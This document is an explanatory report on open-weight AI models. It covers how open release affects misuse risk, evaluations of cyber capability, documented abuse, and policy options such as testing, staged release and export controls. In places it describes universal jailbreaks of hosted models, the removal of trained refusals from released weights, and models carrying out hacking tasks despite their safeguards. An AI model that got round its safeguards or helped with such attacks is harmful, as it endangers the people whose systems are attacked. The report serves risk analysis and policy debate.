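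A provider can also close the accounts of people who misuse its model, though someone with many accounts, as Moonshot allegedly had, can continue. Repairing a jailbroken model doesn't undo the answers it has already given. These measures also work only if the provider looks for problems and acts on them. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that their providers had not searched thoroughly.

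The advantage of a hosted model therefore depends on how careful the company is. A careful company can make its service much harder to misuse than any open model and can keep improving its safeguards, while a careless one may offer little more protection than an open model. Even a careful developer of an open model has to get the safeguards right before release, and the evidence so far is that someone who wants to remove them can.

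## How much does open release add to the risk of misuse?

Open release has clearly made it easier to produce images of child abuse. It also adds to the risk of cyber attacks. The open-weight models of 2026 have raised that risk quickly, although investigators have publicly traced few attacks to them. The evidence is too limited to say how much open models add to the risk of biological weapons.

### What to compare a release with

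Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If criminals can already get convincing phishing emails from last year's open model, a new model that also writes them adds little risk. Estimating marginal risk requires asking what attackers could do before, what the release adds, how defenders would respond, and what nobody could undo if the estimate were wrong.

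Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared existing open models with a version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made as dangerous as it could. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to that version. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what people could do with open models.

Every release raises the baseline for measuring the next model's marginal risk. If each open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk keeps growing. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models can build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the best score for an open model rose from 24% in June 2026 to 32% in July and 54% in August. A developer should therefore also compare its model with a fixed point, such as the best open model from a year earlier.

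The added risk also depends on the attacker. In a 2024 Tech Brew interview, *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani pointed out that a government may be able to build a comparable model itself, so a release adds little to what it can do. A release adds more for a small criminal group, which can't build such a model.

Someone else may also release a similar model soon. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. If Stoica is right, any single release mainly gives attackers a capability some months earlier. That still matters if defenders would have used those months to repair their software.

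### How many months behind?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skill. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards.

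AISI counts the months between the release of an earlier closed model and the release of the open model that performed about as well. This lag doesn't grow over time, unlike Raschka's figure for general capability.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. The US testing centre CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

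The second open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the main simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for cyber tasks. The upper figure of seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek was probably further behind on long attacks.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch AI used a different set of tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. Anthropic's results suggest a shorter lag for one skill, writing exploits. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only about four months before GLM-5.3.

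A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability, because progress is much faster in some months than in others. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warns that its figure for the lag, which is based on comparisons with older models, can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

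CAISI's scale shows the size of a gap more directly. On this scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, so for a gap of *d* points,

ratio of odds = 10^(*d*/400).

A model that solves half of the tasks has 1 to 1 odds of solving a task. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91%. Two models could be six months apart in both 2025 and 2026 but much further apart on this scale in 2026.

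The lag also does not reflect differences in cost. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek stalled early on the main network. But on short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28.

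### What Kimi K3 could and couldn't do

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model, and they published the results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench and The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

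| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Average step reached on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% | 17 |
| Leading US models | Closed | 76.2% | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached that last stage in 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in 20 of them on average. Kimi K3's result could partly be bad luck, since a model with a 5% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about 12% of the time (0.95⁴¹).

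On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had also done so, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who ran it ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, each failed attempt would give defenders a chance to notice. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a way in.

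The testers switched off the filters on the US models to measure the models' full capabilities. The public versions have those filters on, and users can't remove them. Kimi K3 attempted all of the attacks despite its safeguards. The weaker open model may therefore be more useful to a criminal whom the careful providers turn away, which a comparison of raw capability doesn't show.

### The release of GLM-5.3

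Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, in which a model has to find known vulnerabilities in source code and prove it by triggering an error. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai ran the 1,507 tasks once, so the lead over Mythos 5 amounts to about 11 tasks. With that many tasks, the standard error of a single score is

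√(0.845 × 0.155 / 1507) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 percentage points, which is more than the lead. The three models are best regarded as tied at finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning them into attacks, with 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Even so, it had more than doubled GLM-5.2's score.

Z.ai at first held back the weights for testing. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe three protections Z.ai had added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or changed the model. But it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", as Axios reports, and argued that software developers and small security teams should have strong defensive tools too.

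On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the announcement and warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* responds that the threat may be smaller than the alarm suggests, citing Kimi K3's failure to run arbitrary code. That is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark.

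Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. The licence lets almost anyone use, change and resell the model. The one unusual condition, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, is that companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before they sell access to it. This might restrain a large cloud provider, but it does not stop a ransomware gang from using the model.

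In Anthropic's own analysis, published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks by itself, and that its lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". The model's capability matters more here than its safeguards, because a skilled attacker could have removed even stronger refusals with further training.

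Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to Claude and loses business when customers switch to free models. It had also released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants more American open models. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models.

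Testers who don't sell a rival model broadly agree with Anthropic about what GLM-5.3 can do. In mid-September, CAISI had already called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones.

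The most worrying result came on 29 October from Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to develop working attacks from the security fixes for six Firefox releases. Firefox's developers publish the source code of a fix before the corrected version reaches users, so anyone who works out from the code what was wrong can attack people who don't have the fix yet. The attacks needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. Skilled attackers have long used this method, but the release of GLM-5.3 makes it affordable for people who lack the skill and lets them use it without any provider watching.

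### Misuse that people have documented

Capability tests measure only what a model could do for an attacker. The best evidence of actual harm concerns images. Bommasani said in the 2024 interview that evidence of marginal risk was "incredibly comprehensive" for child-abuse images and for sexual images of people who had not consented. Citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, Bommasani said the amount of child-abuse material online had grown about tenfold in 12 to 18 months.

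Much of the AI-generated child abuse imagery came from open models such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. A hosted service can block requests for these images and report the user, but nobody sees what a person generates at home. The images also harm children who don't appear in them, because police trying to identify and rescue real victims lose time on images of children who don't exist.

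These figures are two years old and concern image generators. They show that open release can add a great deal of harm when the tool alone is enough to cause it and no filter blocks the misuse. They provide little evidence about language models, because a criminal using one usually still has to break into a network or deceive someone. Bommasani placed voice-cloning scams between these two cases, because it was unclear how well existing fraud defences would work against them.

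There are few public examples of cyber attacks with open models. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026. This doesn't show that the attackers used an open-weight model, because open-source agent software, which lets a model run commands and use files, can also call a closed model. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, thinks much of the danger comes from the agent software.

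The best-documented attacks with AI used a hosted model. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. It later reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the same tool against about thirty targets and broken into a few of them. Both cases show that attackers do not need open weights, and that a provider's safeguards can fail for a while even at a company that takes them seriously.

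Anthropic knew about these attacks because it could read the traffic and link it to accounts. If the same people had used GLM-5.3 on their own server, the victims might have known only that someone had broken in. Bommasani noted a similar problem with disinformation: researchers may see a campaign but can't tell whether the people behind it used a language model, let alone which one. The shortage of known cases involving open models is therefore weak evidence that they are safe or that hosted models cause more harm.

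In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects private use to change how criminals work. Saxe argues that no single task holds most criminal groups back, so they benefit from an assistant that can help with many tasks at once. One person could manage a team of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in, as in Anthropic's cases, but with nobody monitoring the model. This is a plausible forecast, and it suggests that testing one skill at a time could understate how much a release adds to the risk.

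In biology, the older evidence pointed to little marginal risk. Bommasani cited studies by OpenAI, the research organisation RAND and the UK institute. These studies generally found that models gave no statistically significant advantage over tools such as a search engine, but the models they tested are now very old.

The 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 don't establish how much open release adds to the risk of misuse. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind leading closed ones. Neither that result nor the model's readiness to answer biology questions shows whether it could help a beginner get further towards a weapon than a search engine could. To find out, researchers would have to give the same practical tasks to beginners with each tool and compare how far they got. One successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people, so even a small increase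 in its probability might outweigh a large increase in ordinary fraud.

### What defenders gain from the same release

Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the flaws affected operating systems, browser engines and network software, and that some were about 40 years old. If the maintainers fix them, everyone who uses the software benefits.

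This benefit comes from the model, however, not from releasing its weights. Z.ai reported the vulnerabilities on the day of the announcement, eleven days before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Its "open shield" programme offers maintainers of open-source software free security audits and free use of the model, according to 北京日报's *北京自研大模型网络安全能力实现重大突破* (2026). The programme could work just as well if the model ran only on Z.ai's own servers. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview closed, and the defenders it gave access to still found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

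Open release itself helps defenders whom no company has chosen for special access. They can start at once, keep their data private and work without a filter, as Hugging Face did in July. Researchers who study attacks may benefit most. Foerster says that providers offer special access to people working on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how fast people install fixes. A defender who finds a flaw has to report it, wait for a fix and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. A large software company with automatic updates may benefit overall, but a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated for years will probably be worse off. Epoch AI's Firefox result shows that even a browser with automatic updates can leave attackers time to exploit a flaw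 between the publication of a fix and the release of the update. Developers could shorten that time by publishing the two closer together.

The Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already assume that attackers will have these tools, and in June their cyber-security agencies jointly called on organisations to prepare. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious actors.

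### What nobody can take back

By 2 September, eight days after the release, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. Other people had already published compressed copies that need less memory, and one set of these had another 74,544 downloads. The number of people who downloaded the models is lower, because one user or automated system may download a model many times. But the other copies would have remained even if Z.ai had deleted its own files that day.

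People can also make a released model more dangerous later. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, and two months of this work more than doubled the model's score at building attacks. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so any group with enough computing power and skill could have attempted the same, though few have Z.ai's resources. A safety test on release day measures only what the model can do that day, so CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 could not show how much further training would raise its score.

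The danger from an open model can shrink over time, even though its release is permanent. GLM-5.3 will be less useful for breaking into computers once people have repaired the flaws it can find, and defenders will have stronger models by then, though old equipment that nobody updates will stay exposed. An image generator that makes abuse pictures will work as well in ten years as it does today, because software updates don't protect against it. The same may be true of a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so developers have more reason to be cautious about releasing biological knowledge than the ability to find bugs.

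## What do supporters and critics of open release want, and do their arguments hold?

Supporters and critics of open release disagree mainly about whether anyone other than the developer should be able to stop the release of the most capable models. Almost nobody prominent in the debate wants to ban all open-weight models. The arguments for openness hold up well for guard models and other modest tools. They are weaker for a model that can break into computers by itself, because the people most likely to misuse it have no reason to install a safer version.

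### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposed restrictions.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training a model themselves, that competition lowers prices, and that customers keep control of their data. They concede that nobody can control weights after release, but think openness may still be safer because closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They want the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that closed companies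 have legitimate concerns about unlawful copying.

The first signatories of the open-weights letter included the model developers Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral and Reflection, the technology suppliers Dell, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator. Hugging Face and Arena, which host and rank models, also signed. The others were Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the American Innovators Network. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says that none of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model.

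OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, and the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to an updated copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI had said that it supported openness within a national framework, without explaining how the framework would work, and a company can hold that view and still oppose "premature" restrictions. Its signature looked like a reversal because, two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models.

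Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

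Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for war or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. Amodei therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation. Amodei also wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to address the separate danger of cyber and biological attacks.

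Amodei also disputes the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while even a successful vaccine programme takes years. The signatories' evidence doesn't address this objection because it comes mostly from software, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within days.

### Who gains from each position

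Each company's position fits its business.

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposes restrictions | Sells chips to people who run open models |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon | Signed the letter | Rent out computers that run open models, and sell closed models too |
| Meta, Mistral | Signed the letter | Publish open models |
| Replit and similar companies | Signed the letter | Pay less for the models in their products |
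| OpenAI | Signed, but wants a national framework | Sells closed models and wants predictable rules |
| Anthropic | Opposes a ban, wants tests and chip controls | Sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones |
| Z.ai | Wants open release with risk management | Needs permission to keep publishing |

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, so users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has raised the opposite suspicion about the closed laboratories, that safety rules could shut out their competitors.

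These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't make the arguments wrong. Some people who make similar arguments don't sell models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues were more cautious, arguing in 2023 that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly and that developers could provide many of the benefits of open release in other ways.

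### Does publishing weights spread power?

Supporters of open release expect AI to become as necessary as electricity, but only a few companies can afford to build the best models. If those companies keep the weights private, they decide what everyone else pays and who gets access. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent tools they can't inspect or change.

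Open weights do limit this power. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could put pressure on prices. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep using it if the developer later raises prices.

But the developer still decides whether there will be a next version. Meta was the best-known supporter of open models until 2025, when it delayed its largest one and suggested it might keep future models closed. Its licence for Llama 3.2 also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get permission, so Meta's largest rivals could not use the model freely.

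Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and giving more people a say in how it is governed. Publishing weights clearly helps with use and partly helps with development. It doesn't give the public a vote on what a company builds. It also permanently removes everyone's ability to decide how the model may be used, because no parliament can later restrict what people do with copies it can't find.

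### Weights are not source code

The signatories compare open models with open-source software, which runs most of the internet. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta likewise compared open models with Linux, the free operating system on most web servers. The argument is that when anyone can read the code, people will find and fix each fault.

*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) examines how open development works in software. Intel and AMD, for example, write code that makes Linux run well on their chips and submit it to the main project. The maintainers can read, test and merge each change, and then every user benefits. A group that wants to take a project in another direction can copy it, as Apple did when it built part of macOS on open-source code.

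Neither process works as well with weights. Nobody can read a few billion numbers and see which ones make a model biased. Someone can train the model to behave better, but a maintainer can't review the resulting changes line by line or easily combine them with other people's. When the developer releases a new model, outsiders may have to repeat their work. Without the training data, they can't rebuild the model with a different design.

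Outsiders can make real repairs, and Nobel and colleagues go too far if they mean to deny this. BraveGuard, for example, is a much improved version of a Qwen guard. AI Frontiers counted more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen by August 2025. Outsiders can also find faults by testing a model, even if they can't trace the cause. Finding the fault is enough when a guard model misses Swahili insults, because a platform that trains a better version will want to use it.

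The comparison with software fails for misuse. Old copies of Linux can't be recalled, and neither can old copies of a model, but people who run Linux usually want the fix because the flaw endangers their own machine. Someone who wants a model to write malware prefers the copy that will do it, so releasing a safer version helps honest users but doesn't stop the misuse.

### Local control and national independence

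The strongest argument for open safety tools is that they let a hospital or a forum write its own rules and keep private messages on its own machines. Hugging Face's investigators needed that kind of privacy in July.

Critics usually object that local control takes money and skill. A forum that rents an open model from a hosting company gains little privacy, and one that installs the model badly may be less secure than an OpenAI customer. This objection is much weaker for a guard model with 3 billion weights than for a general model with 744 billion. Local control also lets users remove safeguards, which is harmless in a guard model but not in a model that can attack software.

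The US export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 gave governments a stronger reason to favor open weights than any letter could. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. They were offline for nearly three weeks. A ministry abroad that relied on Fable would have lost access without any say in the matter, while one that ran Kimi on its own servers could have kept using it without interruption.

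A country that replaces an American service with a Chinese download gains some control but doesn't become self-sufficient. The ministry can keep its copy, but it still depends on Moonshot for a better model and on foreign companies for chips. Simon Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. China's leaders also see open models as a source of influence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reports that President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI a week before the letter, in a speech that also offered training places to developing countries.

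### Five policies compared

No policy can recover a model that people have already downloaded, so the main differences are in what each could prevent next time.

| Policy | Who would enforce it | Copies already downloaded | Models released abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open unless someone shows a serious risk | A regulator or court, which would have to prove the risk | No effect | No effect |
| Tests before release | A government institute or approved auditors | No effect, though results can warn defenders | Needs the other government's cooperation |
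| Staged release | The developer, unless a law requires it | No effect | Works only if foreign developers adopt it |
| Public money for safer open models | The agency that pays | Some users may switch | Some users may switch |
| Export controls | The US Commerce Department | No effect | Chip controls can slow the training of new models |

AI Frontiers argues that models should be open by default, and that governments should restrict a powerful model only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. The August 2025 article also said that the best models gave criminals only negligible help, which was plausible at the time. Epoch AI has since used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working attacks, so that claim no longer holds for hacking.

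The burden of proof matters because a release can't be undone. Suppose that testing delays a release and that the delay costs the public benefits worth *B*. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *d* the probability that the tests would reveal this, and *H* the harm that stopping the release would then prevent. Leaving aside the cost of the tests and of false alarms, the delay is worthwhile if

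*d* × *p* × *H* > *B*.

If the delay costs $20 million, the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and the tests would catch half of such models, then *H* has to exceed $4 billion for testing to be worth the delay. A large cyber attack could reach that figure, and a pandemic would far exceed it. But *H* is close to zero if criminals can already download an equally dangerous model. Much of the dispute between supporters and critics is about *p* and *H*, which tests can help estimate.

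The two sides agree more about testing than their dispute over the letter suggests. Amodei wants testing to be mandatory, and AI Frontiers would accept independent evaluation before release if necessary. The proposals differ on what should happen after a bad result. AI Frontiers would have the developer document its decision, whereas the new bills in Congress would let the government block the model. A test that can't stop a release would still inform defenders, but a developer in a hurry could ignore the result.

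Testing also needs enough testers. In a critique of one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a testing requirement will be effective only if CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that the government could test the models itself, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. Open models would take more work to test than closed ones, because the testers would have to train each model to misbehave and measure the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

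Staged release means widening access to a model in steps, each conditional on safety evidence. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, and Z.ai have written the most detailed scheme for this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards.
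- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict access or widen it gradually, for example by starting with vetted researchers or offering the model only through an API.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release.

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people might run the model, who might misuse it and what it could do after further training. It then weighs the possible harm against society's ability to withstand it. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable in three years, once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. The scheme gives no formula for this judgement, so a developer that wants to publish a model has wide discretion to decide that it may.

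Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but its safeguards were still weak when Z.ai published the weights. Each stage is useful only if a bad result can stop the next one. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. That would be safer than a public download, but a single leak would make the weights public.

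Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would rather have the US government pay developers to make safer models. The government would promise American laboratories tens of billions of dollars for open models that met set standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. Closed laboratories could also sell the right to distil their models. Hedlin hopes that good American open models would spread better safeguards and make an agreement with China easier, since both countries would then have open models to regulate.

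The money could pay for excellent guard models and better research into tamper resistance. It can't yet pay for a powerful general model with safeguards that withstand tampering, because every defended model in TamperBench failed. Even if such a model existed, a criminal would download GLM-5.3 instead. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is a more promising use of the money, as long as no other developer publishes a comparable model without the filter.

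Export controls work best on physical goods such as chips, because customs officers can't stop a file that thousands of people have copied. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. Amodei supports chip controls because China's production of its own chips is limited. These controls would slow the training of future models, although smuggling already weakens their effect, but they would do nothing about existing models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

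Independent testing with the power to stop a release is the only one of these policies that directly addresses a dangerous model before it is released, which can't be undone. Its great weakness is that an American or European regulator can't stop Z.ai from publishing in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too.

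### The rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act already treats open models differently. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give regulators and customers technical documentation, but waives this duty if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use. These developers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

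The waiver ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Foreign developers that put a model on the EU market have the same duties. A voluntary code explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and stresses safeguards and documentation beforehand. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but copies on private computers would remain.

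The United States has no comparable federal law, but the government already influences some releases. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Members of Congress now want to put such powers into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It doesn't discuss open weights, but some of the effects on them are fairly easy to infer.

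| Bill | Main rule | Likely effect on open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test models inside companies, and models must meet federal standards | The government could stop publication, and developers might be liable for what downloaded copies do |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before release | They would need it before publishing the weights |
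| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations check models, with no binding federal safety standards | Easier to satisfy, though the government could still block a release |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could matter most. It would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Anthropic can watch for such actions and close an account, but the developer of an open model can't. If the rule covered every modified copy, few companies would risk publishing a capable model, but if it covered only the original version, a developer could still release a model that others would predictably make dangerous.

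*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, also proposes emergency powers to stop dangerous models. An emergency order would stop a hosted model within hours, but for an open model it could at most remove the official download from American sites. Most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months, while Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months.

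Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Its effect on open release depends on which copies of a model it covers. No open-weight developer can comply if it covers every copy, but if it covers only copies that the developer runs, an open release satisfies the law without making anyone safer. California faced the same problem with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the bill's "full shutdown" rule set off a debate about open-source development.

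These bills also do not cover the best-documented harm from open models, which is the generation of child-abuse images. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An image generator that produces child-abuse images would not meet that definition, so other laws have to address it.

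### Could a rule leave guards and verifiers free?

A rule could easily exempt small guards. Training a model takes roughly

calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens.

A guard with 3 billion weights, such as Shieldstral, would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations only after training on about 560 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use. But the threshold could miss dangerous models. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion weights per token, so a model of that design could train on more than 40 trillion tokens before reaching it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which partly solves this.

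Company size is a poor basis for deciding which developers a law should cover. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier federal draft that covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. That limit protects a university laboratory, but it also exempts a small company with a very capable model.

It would be better to base the rules on what a model can do after hostile training. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise recommends rules based on capability and risk instead of openness alone. Amodei would exempt less capable models from the full requirements, as would Tse and colleagues. The threshold should be a fixed level of danger. If the rules covered only models close to the best closed ones, a model that can build attacks would escape them once the closed laboratories moved far enough ahead.

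Exempting any model called a "guard" from the rules would be a mistake, because a developer could then avoid them by releasing a powerful model as a moderation tool. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training a general model, and someone with the weights could retrain it for other work.

Even a well-drafted rule would hinder some safety work. The best open judges of long policies and of other agents' work are large general models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and their successors are the models a regulator would most want to examine. Code verifiers are also difficult to regulate, because a model that finds bugs for a maintainer can find them for an attacker. A regulator could leave Shieldstral and most other small guards alone, but it would sometimes have to weigh the benefit of a better open verifier against the danger of releasing that same model.
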